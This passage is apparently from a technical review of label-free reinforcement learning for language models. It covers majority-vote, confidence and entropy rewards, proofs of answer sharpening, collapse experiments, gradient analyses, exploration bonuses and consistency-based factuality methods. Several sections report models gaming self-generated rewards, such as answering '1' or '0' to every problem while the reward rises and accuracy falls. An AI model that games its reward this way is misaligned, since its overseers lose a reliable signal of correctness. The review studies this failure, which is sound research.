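The prompt can matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) assigned rewards by coin toss and replaced the questions with strings of random tokens. With OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the results differed sharply depending on whether the random tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper's explanation is that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce.

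A gain over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that agreement or confidence taught the model anything about correctness. A better comparison is the same model trained on the same prompts with random rewards. TTRL's gain of 36.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 is 15 points larger than the gain from random rewards, though the set-ups differ too much for that difference to be exact. Llama 3.1 8B's gain of 15.1 points is stronger evidence than its size suggests, because random rewards improved Llama models so little in the experiments the review covers.

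### How the majority answer takes over

Sharpening is training that moves probability towards answers the model already preferred. He et al. prove that, under two assumptions, training with a majority-vote reward sharpens a model's answers to a single problem until it always gives the same one.

The proof starts from a known solution to the training goal. If the reward stays fixed, the model that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

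$$\pi'(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $\pi$ is the model before the update and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0. It therefore multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by $\alpha=e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the rest alone, before the division by $Z$. If the majority answer has probability $p$ before the update, it has probability

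$$p'=\frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p+(1-p)}$$

afterwards. All the other answers together have probability $1-p'=(1-p)/(\alpha p+1-p)$. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\alpha\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $\alpha$, whether or not it is right. After $k$ updates the odds are $\alpha^k$ times what they were, so $p$ approaches 1 as $k$ grows. The probabilities of the other answers all shrink by the same factor, so their ratios to one another stay the same.

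Suppose $\alpha=2$, so the odds double at each step. A wrong answer starts with 40% of the probability, the right answer has 30%, and a second wrong answer has 30%.

| Step | Odds of the majority answer | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 57% | 21% | 21% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 73% | 14% | 14% | 0.77 |
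| 3 | 5.33 | 84% | 8% | 8% | 0.55 |

The average reward equals the majority answer's share, so it more than doubles while accuracy falls from 30% to 8%. If the right answer had started with a 40% share, accuracy would have risen to 84% by the same arithmetic.

Training also removes the disagreement between samples that would have warned a user. At the start, repeated samples disagree and semantic entropy is close to its maximum for three answers. After ten steps, the wrong answer has a probability of 99.9%, so there is about a 98% chance that 15 samples would all give it. The confabulation has become a self-consistent error, which no check based on agreement can detect. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this cycle in TTRL, with a popular wrong answer gaining votes from round to round, and proposes checking answers with an external tool before the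 vote.

### The two assumptions

The theorem's first assumption is that the majority answer never changes during training. This is reasonable with many samples, because the vote then almost always picks the most probable answer, and each update makes that answer more probable. The assumption is less safe with few samples. If the 30% outside the two leading answers were spread over many different answers, the right answer would get more votes than the wrong one about 15% of the time with 64 samples, and about 29% of the time with the eight that He and colleagues used by default. Training would then sometimes reward the right answer, and a run of such votes early on could make it the most probable one.

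The second assumption is that each update moves $p$ at least some fixed fraction of the distance to $p'$. Actual training takes one small step per vote and covers only part of that distance. He and colleagues first state the assumption as a requirement that $p$ rises at each step, but their proof uses the stronger fixed-fraction condition. Without it, $p$ could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off below 1.

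If both assumptions hold, $p$ converges to 1, and the model's final distribution is its original one restricted to responses that end in the initial majority answer. The reasoning can still vary between responses, but the answer is always the same. The remaining probability, $1-p$, eventually shrinks by a constant factor at each step. That factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$ if every update reaches its optimum, and closer to 1 if updates fall short of it.

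To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four maths problems, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose at each of the first ten steps. Across the four problems, that share was 7% to 15% at the first step and 98.5% to 99.8% at the fiftieth.

The derivation also measures the KL penalty from the current model at each step, so the penalty never pulls the model back to its starting point. If it were always measured from the original model, the wrong answer in the example would stop at 57%, the value after one full update. This would be a safeguard only if $\beta$ were large. With $\beta=0.1$, $\alpha$ is about 22,000 and the stopping point is above 99.99%. He and colleagues used no KL penalty in their default training runs, so the formula idealises what they did.

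The theorem covers only the majority-vote reward. For EMPO, a full update multiplies the ratio between two answers' current shares, $p_1$ and $p_2$, by $e^{(p_1-p_2)/\beta}$. In the example, this factor is only $2^{0.1}$, or 1.07, at the first step, but it grows as the lead widens. He and colleagues sketch a similar argument for the token-entropy reward. They say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis, because a response can have high self-certainty even if the model is unlikely to produce it.

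The theorem describes where training ends up, given the initial majority, but it can't show whether that majority is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal framework for when majority-vote labels can be trusted.

### One problem treated alone

The proof follows the answer distribution for one problem and assumes that only that problem's own reward changes it. If this described training on a whole benchmark, the majority answer to every problem would stay the same, so accuracy under voting would never change and single-response accuracy could at best rise to the original voting accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample accuracy on MATH-500 would have stayed at 66.4% instead of rising to 85.2%. As Wilson and colleagues argue, the theorem doesn't account for all problems sharing one set of model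 weights, which means an update for one problem also changes the answers to others.

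## Why these rewards help at first and often collapse

The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one problem can spread useful reasoning habits to the others. It can also spread the shortcut of giving the same answer to every question. A model that does this always agrees with itself, so it gets the maximum reward for agreement.

### One answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on DAPO, a set of 17,398 maths problems. At first, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as it did with gold labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell just as the reward jumped, while a model trained on gold labels kept improving. After 1,200 steps, the majority-vote model answered every problem with some incoherent tokens followed by "1". Researchers use "collapse" to mean the stage of training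 in which the self-generated reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it gave "0" as its final answer to every problem. When asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, then answered 0. All the samples ended in 0, so they all earned the full reward.

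The reward depends only on the final answer, so training can change the answer without changing the reasoning before it. The reasoning in the sucrose response contains the correct amount, but comparing only the final answers would show perfect agreement and a semantic entropy of 0.

### Five rewards and how they fail

He et al. tested whether collapse depends on the choice of reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. Three were majority vote, self-certainty and token entropy. The fourth multiplied the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and the fifth averaged their logarithms.

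| Reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Product of token probabilities | Responses became very short |
| Average token log-probability | Responses became repetitive |
| Token entropy | Responses became repetitive |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. Multiplying token probabilities favours short responses, because each extra token lowers the product. Averaging over tokens favours padding. For example, suppose a response has 100 tokens of reasoning with an average entropy of 0.5, and the model adds 400 tokens of repeated text with an average entropy of 0.01. The average for the whole response falls from 0.5 to 0.11, although the reasoning hasn't changed.

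He and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data. They suggest that the cause may be a fundamental limit rather than poor engineering.

The ranking of the rewards is less certain. Rahman et al. found that self-certainty collapsed in every setting they tried, including one where majority vote stayed stable. He et al. tuned each reward separately, which may explain why the two studies differ. Majority vote was also unreliable in Rahman et al.'s experiments, giving lasting gains only to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics.

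He et al. trained the model on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, rewarding a high average log-probability. After 100 passes, the model's greedy answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the kind of answer it had started with, right or wrong. Their theorem describes this sharpening for majority-vote rewards.

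### Small and large training sets

He et al. then trained the model with a majority-vote reward on subsets of DAPO containing between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. When they repeated some of the runs with different random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. Training directly on the 40 problems of a maths competition was also stable, and it raised accuracy on both that competition and AIME 2024.

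These results help explain why test-time training often works, since test sets are usually small. But the safe number of problems must vary between models. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all 500 problems of MATH-500, and its accuracy rose by 37 points.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a small set is safe because the model soon settles on one answer to each problem. All the samples then agree, so the advantages are zero and the model stops changing. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree. They also suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

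The difficulty of the training problems also affects collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse after three passes, with accuracy close to that from training with gold labels on the whole set. They got similar results whether they chose the easy problems using gold labels or took those on which the model agreed with itself most. The reward quickly reached about 0.9 on these problems, so a shortcut could raise it only a little.

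He et al. also use the timing of collapse to judge a starting model. They record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match the rewards gold labels would have given. Across seven models, those that reached this point later also gained more from training with gold labels, and the test used less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. He et al. say the test needs no gold labels, but their definition requires them to tell when the 1% threshold has been reached.

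### Checking an answer instead of voting on it

He and colleagues expect rewards from external checks, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, to avoid collapse because these checks don't become less reliable as the model changes. They tested a related idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then answered a second prompt asking whether that solution was correct. They used the second answer as the reward.

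Accuracy rose well above the level reached with the average log-probability reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy later recovered. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model learned with only one of them.

The experiment is weaker evidence for outside checks than it appears. He et al. class this reward as external, but the model being trained judges the answers. The reward works because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. The average log-probability reward was also easy to beat because it had already failed through repetition. Majority vote would have been a harder comparison.

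### Learning from wrong answers

Rewarding wrong answers can improve a model's accuracy on other problems, which suggests that training does more than strengthen the answers it rewards. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems where a wrong answer had won the model's 64-sample vote, usually by a wide margin. Training used votes of eight samples. One or two of the majority answers were right at a few early steps, and none were after 100 steps. Accuracy still improved on two other sets of competition problems.

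They also trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. These were the same two problems it had corrected when trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct. Since Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, neither experiment shows that the wrong labels taught the model anything.

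Wilson and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. Each training step adds up the changes computed from many problems and applies the total to the shared weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them. A wrong label therefore does little damage alone, and the harm depends on whether many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

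### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let $u_{\text{gold}}$ be the change to the weights that gold labels would produce for a batch, and $u_{\text{vote}}$ the change that majority-vote labels produce. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

$$u_{\text{vote}}=(1-s)\,u_{\text{gold}}+e,$$

where $e$ is at right angles to $u_{\text{gold}}$. The number $s$ is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that the vote fails to deliver. Shrinkage only slows training down, much like a lower learning rate. The vector $e$ is the misdirection, which moves the model somewhere that gold labels wouldn't. If $m$ is the length of $e$ divided by the length of $u_{\text{gold}}$, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

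$$\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{(1-s)^2+m^2}}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on Qwen3-4B-Base, $s$ was 0.02 and $m$ was 0.24, which gives a cosine of 0.97, or an angle of 14 degrees.

Whether misdirection shrinks as the batch grows depends on the average cosine between pairs of problems' contributions. Call it $\rho_{\text{gold}}$ for the gold contributions and $\rho_{\text{err}}$ for the errors that wrong labels cause. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ problems have wrong labels and each error is about as large as a typical gold contribution. Then

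$$m^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_{\text{err}}}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_{\text{gold}}}.$$

The table gives $m$ for an invented case in which 30% of labels are wrong and $\rho_{\text{gold}}$ is 0.02.

| Problems in the batch | Unrelated errors, $\rho_{\text{err}}=0$ | Shared errors, $\rho_{\text{err}}=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the batch size, while the gold contributions add up. Shared errors also add up, so a larger batch does not remove them. In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the average cosine between gold contributions was 0.022 on problems where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 on the rest. The average cosine between errors was below 0.0005 in both groups, about the same as for random rewards.

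### Gradients from five models

Wilson and colleagues took five models before training, split the problems into two halves, and compared the majority-vote update from one half with the gold update from the other. Even two gold updates from different problems don't match closely, so the fair benchmark is how well two gold updates agree. The last column estimates the cosine for an unlimited batch, and sampling error can push it slightly above 1.

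| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Unlimited batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

Updates from the vote therefore pointed in the gold direction about as well as updates from gold labels did. But the comparison left out every problem on which the responses were all right or all wrong, because gold labels give no update there. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this removed 92 of 256 problems. The comparison therefore misses the errors that occur when every response is wrong but one wrong answer is more common than the others, and the vote pushes the model towards it.

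A second experiment separated the effect of the number of wrong labels from the effect of their pattern. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the researchers reversed some of the rewards that gold labels had assigned. In one version, they chose which rewards to reverse at random. In the other, they reversed the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones for every problem.

| Share reversed | At random | By the length rule |
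|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The figures are again estimated cosines with the gold update. At 30%, random reversals left the direction intact (though the estimate is noisy), while the length rule turned the update slightly against the gold direction. The random result follows from a short calculation. If a reward $r$ of 0 or 1 flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its average value is

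$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon\,(1-r)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,r.$$

Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is 30%, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its original size.

Majority vote scored 0.997 on the same responses, with 7.5% of its rewards wrong. Intuitor's self-certainty reward scored 0.902. It favours confident wording on every problem, so its errors all go in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail in the same way when the same misconception affects many questions.

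### Gold labels still end ahead

Despite agreement at each step, training with gold labels and training with majority votes produced different results. After 20 steps, gold labels had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's 64-sample voting accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority votes had raised it only to 77.2%. Single-response accuracy differed less, rising 26 points with gold labels and 24 with votes. Doubling the batch size didn't close the gap in voting accuracy at step 10, so Wilson and colleagues conclude that misdirection within single steps can't explain it. The problems left out of the gradient comparison may partly explain the gap.

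Of the 66 hardest MATH-500 problems with a wrong majority answer at the start, 13 had a right one by step 20, even though the model wasn't training on those problems. That is about three times as many as resampling alone would produce, which supports the idea that training on some problems can correct answers to others. But voting accuracy rose only 2.5 points overall, compared with 19 points in TTRL, where a different model trained on MATH-500 itself.

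### Why the number of problems matters

Wilson and colleagues' account explains why errors can cancel, but not why a model would end up answering "1" to everything. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this as a race between two processes. Suppose every problem has two possible answers, plus and minus. Let $z_i$ be the log-odds that the model answers plus to problem $i$, and write

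$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

Here $u_i$ is specific to problem $i$, while $v$ is common to all the problems and could be, for example, a general preference for plus. $\lambda$ is how strongly the answers depend on $v$.

If a model answers plus with probability $p$ and each vote has three samples, majority-vote training changes the log-odds at an average rate proportional to

$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This push is zero at a probability of 0.5, strongest at about 0.79, and weak again when the model is nearly certain. Take two problems on which the model answers plus with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, so their effects on the common part cancel. If chance raises the probabilities to about 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become 0.068 and −0.024, and their sum moves the answers to both problems further towards plus. A small shared bias thus reinforces itself while the model is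 undecided. If the probabilities had started at 0.95 and 0.05, the same shift in log-odds would have produced a net push back towards balance.

Each problem also becomes more certain of its own answer, which eventually stops the shared bias from growing. With $N$ problems, each receives only a $1/N$ share of the training, so this takes longer in a larger set. The common part learns from every problem, so the bias grows at a speed that doesn't depend on $N$. Collapse begins at a critical number of problems, approximately

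$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\bigl[F^\star/F(a)\bigr]},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance bias, $a$ is the model's starting confidence in log-odds, $F(a)$ is the push at that confidence, and $F^\star$ is the strongest possible push, about 0.096. In words, it takes fewer problems to cause collapse if the answers depend more on the common part, if the chance bias is larger, or if the model starts out less certain.

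In Ding's simulations, the numerator was about 2.6. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a starting probability of 62% for each preferred answer, the formula gives about 510 problems, close to the 536 in the simulations. Doubling $\lambda$ divides this number by four. Starting at 75% instead of 62% raises it to about 10,000 by the formula, or 8,740 in the simulations. If the starting probability is above 79%, the model predicts no collapse with any number of problems. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that easy problems are safer.

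Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. The network collapsed more often when it was trained on more problems. It never collapsed when Ding changed the design so that no common preference for one answer was possible, and it collapsed again when Ding added the preference back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but collapse was harder to predict in advance. Predictions made from the network before training were right in 71% of conditions, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

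Ding hasn't tested the theory on a pretrained language model. The critical number of 536 is just above the range of 128 to 512 that He and colleagues found, but this isn't a successful prediction because Ding chose $\lambda=0.1$ for the simulation.

### What exploration can preserve

Exploration is any part of the training objective that keeps a model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how much of it a single problem needs. In their simplest case, the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it. A second term, with weight $c$, pulls the probabilities of all $n$ possible answers towards equality. They prove that

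- if $c<\dfrac{1}{n}$, training almost always concentrates on the answer that was most likely at the start;
- if $c>\dfrac{n}{4(n-1)}$, the answers always become equally likely;
- between the two values, the result depends on the starting probabilities.

For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. Preventing collapse in this way has a drawback, because a model that assigns all ten answers equal probability can't be used to choose one.

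A bonus for rare answers can keep the answers varied while still leaving one in front. If an answer appears $k$ times among $G$ samples, let its bonus be $-b\ln(k/G)$. Near collapse, a typical group with any disagreement has $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one other. The leading answer earns 1 for winning the vote, and the other answer's bonus is larger by $b\ln(G-1)$. The rare answer therefore has the higher total if

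$$b>\frac{1}{\ln(G-1)},$$

which is 0.51 for eight samples. This holds if the bonus enters before GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When nearly all the samples agree, that deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies the reward for agreement. A bonus added afterwards has to be two to three times as large.

None of these methods can correct a wrong majority on a problem considered alone. Hwang and Hwang prove this for any smooth training rule that treats all answers alike. For a right answer to overtake a wrong one, the two would first have to become equally likely, and the rule would then keep them tied. Running the rule backwards from a tie also keeps them tied, so answers that start with different probabilities never tie or change places. If a wrong answer starts at 40% and the right one at 30%, exploration can stop the right answer from disappearing, but it can't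 make it more likely than the wrong one.

They tested the bonus on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, the model collapsed to a single answer on 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked. With $b=0.6$, added before the division, it collapsed on less than 2%. The table gives average accuracy after 200 steps.

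| | Untrained | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response is right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 is right | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| A separate model picks one of 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more right answers available but lost most of the improvement in single responses. Even so, the untrained model's samples gave the best results when Hwang and Hwang had a second model, trained to judge reasoning, pick the best response (last row). If a good checker is available, it may be better not to train on agreement.

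### Co-rewarding and other remedies

Co-rewarding tries to make the reward depend less on how a question is worded. The model answers both the original question $x$ and a rephrased version $x'$. He and colleagues give the reward for a response $y$ to the original question as

$$r(y)=\mathbb{1}\bigl[a(y)=\hat a(x)\bigr]+\mathbb{1}\bigl[a(y)=\hat a(x')\bigr],$$

where $a(y)$ is the response's final answer, and $\hat a(x)$ and $\hat a(x')$ are the majority answers to the two versions. Return to the bike trip problem, where the right answer is 25. If a confusing phrase makes 40 the majority answer to the original, but 25 wins on the rephrased version, then both answers earn 1 and training no longer favours 40. An answer that wins on both earns 2.

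This should help with errors that depend on wording, but it can't help with errors that persist after rephrasing, which are common. In the finance study by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, the models were highly consistent across altered questions on 60% of their wrong answers. The formula also doesn't rule out collapse. A model that answers "1" to every question, rephrased or not, still earns the maximum of 2.

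Early stopping is simpler. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO with gold labels and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on their other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled sample was enough to choose when to stop. They also computed the majority answers once, from the starting model, and trained on those fixed labels. With fixed labels, a model that always answers "1" earns no reward on most problems. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was about as high as with labels that changed during training.

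Rahman and colleagues instead changed the model before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama on 43,500 worked solutions that included the reasoning and ended in correct answers. Majority-vote training then improved the model, especially when they had also pretrained it further on mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone didn't have this effect. The method still needs gold labels, but at an earlier stage, because it requires a large set of verified solutions.

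### Where the explanations conflict

Under these theories, a vote can't correct a wrong majority on a problem trained alone, so any correction has to come from training on other problems. In one of their experiments, Hwang and Hwang saw shared weights change which answer was most common, an effect their single-problem theory leaves out. Shared weights can correct a wrong answer by spreading reasoning habits that help on many problems. They also make collapse possible, because a preference for answering "1" can spread the same way and replace correct answers.

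The practical advice is harder to reconcile. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems because errors can build up when problems repeat. But in He and colleagues' experiments, repeating a handful of problems was safe, while using a large set caused collapse. Part of the conflict comes from measuring different sizes. Wilson and colleagues' cancellation depends on the number of problems in one batch, while Ding's critical number is the size of the whole training set and barely changes with batch size.

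The time scales also differ. Wilson and colleagues analysed 20 steps, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model improved for roughly 400 to 600 before it declined. A Llama base model in He and colleagues' experiments collapsed much sooner, by step 40. Wilson and colleagues did find a weak common direction in the errors at different steps, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for gold updates. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would. This may be an early sign of the shared bias in Ding's theory, but neither paper tests the connection.

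Accuracy can fall during training even when the first update points in the right direction. Before training, the majority-vote update for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the update from gold labels. But when Rahman and colleagues trained the same model on maths problems with majority votes, its reward rose and its accuracy fell.

The results on fixed labels also conflict. Shafayat and colleagues found that labels from the starting model worked about as well as updated ones. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as updated ones but delivered much less of the gold update. The two groups used different models and measured different things. Fixed labels could make each step less useful and still give a good final result, because training can continue longer without collapsing.

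## Training for consistency on questions of fact

Four different models could each answer a question the same way every time, however someone words it, and never contradict themselves. Asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the first, which tells the truth, answers no. The second, which repeats popular misconceptions, answers yes. The third, which always voices the opinions of the same invented herbalist, answers that cracking them does so only in people who eat too much salt. The fourth, which declines to answer anything, replies that it can't say.

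A reward for consistency can't rank these models. A majority-vote reward gives each of them the maximum of 1 on every response, so every advantage is zero and training changes nothing. Each model also has a semantic entropy of 0.

Comparing answers to different questions doesn't help either. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general training objective that scores groups of answers to related questions. In its simplest form, the score is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. All four models average 0, the highest possible score. Because a model could avoid contradictions by being overly cautious, as the fourth model does, Pres and colleagues suggest combining the objective with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers.

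Each of the three untruthful models requires a different kind of extra condition to exclude it.

| Added condition | Models it excludes | Models it can still accept |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for giving a definite answer | The one that declines | The misconceptions and the character |
| Agreement with a separately trained model | The character, if its opinions are unusual | The misconceptions, if the other model learned them too |
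| A check against reliable sources | The misconceptions and the character, where the sources cover the question | The one that declines |

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward based on the last condition. A response earns 1 if documents retrieved for the question support everything in it, and 0 if it contains an error. "I do not know" counts as acceptable, so the method relies on a KL penalty to stop the model from replacing correct answers with it. With such a penalty, a full update multiplies the probabilities of all acceptable responses by the same factor. A model that starts right 30% of the time, wrong 60% and declining 10% would therefore move towards 75% right and 25% declining, while the model that always declines would not change.

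*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses two separate measures for longer answers: the share of claims that are true and the share of relevant facts included. A model that declines to answer scores 0 on the second. The reward doesn't need retrieval during training, but it relies on facts that the base model knows and the researchers have verified.

### From arithmetic to facts

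In mathematics, training on agreement benefits from wrong answers that differ from one another and reasoning habits that carry over from one problem to the next. Questions of fact often lack both. A popular misconception can lead a model to repeat the same wrong answer, and learning when one bridge opened doesn't help it work out when another did.

Recalling facts may still be partly a general skill. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on one set of factual questions usually improved the accuracy of Llama and OLMo models on others. The only consistent exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Majority votes over up to 64 samples from the models before this training did not reproduce the gains. The models must therefore have contained some facts that were not their most common answers. A majority-vote reward would have marked those facts as wrong,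 at least at the start of training.

### Tuning models on their own confidence

An early attempt to train for factual accuracy without labels used agreement only to rank a model's responses. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to write short biographies and answer medical questions. Their method worked as follows:

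1. Sample several responses to each prompt, ten for a biography and six for a medical question.
2. Use GPT-3.5 to split each response into separate claims and turn each claim into a question.
3. Sample 20 answers to each question and group the equivalent ones. The share of answers in the largest group is the claim's score.
4. Average the scores over the response.
5. Compare every pair of responses to a prompt and mark the one with the higher average as better.
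6. Train the model to make the better response in each pair more likely relative to the other, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Tian and colleagues also trained models on rankings based on Wikipedia, scoring each response by the share of its claims that the relevant article supported. The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per response for models trained on each kind of ranking and for a model fine-tuned on sample responses in the ordinary way.

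| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Tuned on confidence | Tuned on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 right, 12.2 wrong | 10.6 right, 2.9 wrong | 14.8 right, 3.8 wrong |
| Llama 1, medical | 10.8 right, 6.3 wrong | 12.3 right, 6.9 wrong | 10.9 right, 4.5 wrong |
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 right, 5.2 wrong | 11.3 right, 2.1 wrong | 17.1 right, 2.0 wrong |
| Llama 2, medical | 11.8 right, 6.8 wrong | 11.4 right, 4.8 wrong | 12.5 right, 3.5 wrong |

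Tuning on confidence made the biographies much more accurate, but partly by reducing the number of claims in them. For Llama 1, it removed about three-quarters of the wrong claims and almost a quarter of the right ones, which moved it closer to the model that always declines. Tuning on Wikipedia produced more right claims and fewer wrong ones in all four cases.

The comparison somewhat favours tuning with Wikipedia, because the researchers used the same kind of Wikipedia check to grade the results. Human evaluators confirmed that the Wikipedia-tuned Llama 1 had become more accurate, but they didn't rate the model tuned on confidence.

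Two features of the set-up matter when comparing it with later work. All the confidence scores came from Llama 1, so Llama 2 learned from agreement among a different model's answers. The rankings also stayed fixed during training, so neither model could earn a better score by becoming more confident. Both models are now obsolete, but the results remain some of the clearest evidence that training a model on confidence scores can improve its factual accuracy.

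### Internal coherence maximisation

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced a more ambitious method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which looks for consistency across a whole set of questions. A pretrained model labels a set of examples, such as questions with proposed answers to be marked "True" or "False", and is then fine-tuned on those labels.

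Let $D$ be the set of examples $x_i$ with their current labels $y_i$. The first part of the score is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can predict each label when it sees all the other examples and their labels in its prompt:

$$\mathcal{P}(D)=\sum_i \ln P\bigl(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\bigr).$$

By itself, this would reward giving every example the same label, since such labels are easy to predict. The second part, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, therefore counts pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be true. The full score is

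$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\mathcal{I}(D),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance and usually starts at 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of statements. In the first pair, one statement says that honesty is more harmless than lying and the other says the reverse. The second pair compares writing correct code with cheating on its tests in the same way. The logical rule requires one true and one false statement in each pair, which leaves four possible labellings. Mutual predictability favours calling both honesty and correct code more harmless, because those labels fit one concept and the model associates that concept with the word "harmless". CCS can't make this choice, since swapping true and false leaves its loss unchanged.

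There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label eight examples at random and fix any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, usually one that a logical rule connects to an example with a label. Examples can come up again, so early mistakes can be corrected.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more likely in light of all the other labels.
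4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two examples and keep the best one.
5. Keep the new labels if the score rises. If the score falls by $d$, keep them with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on.

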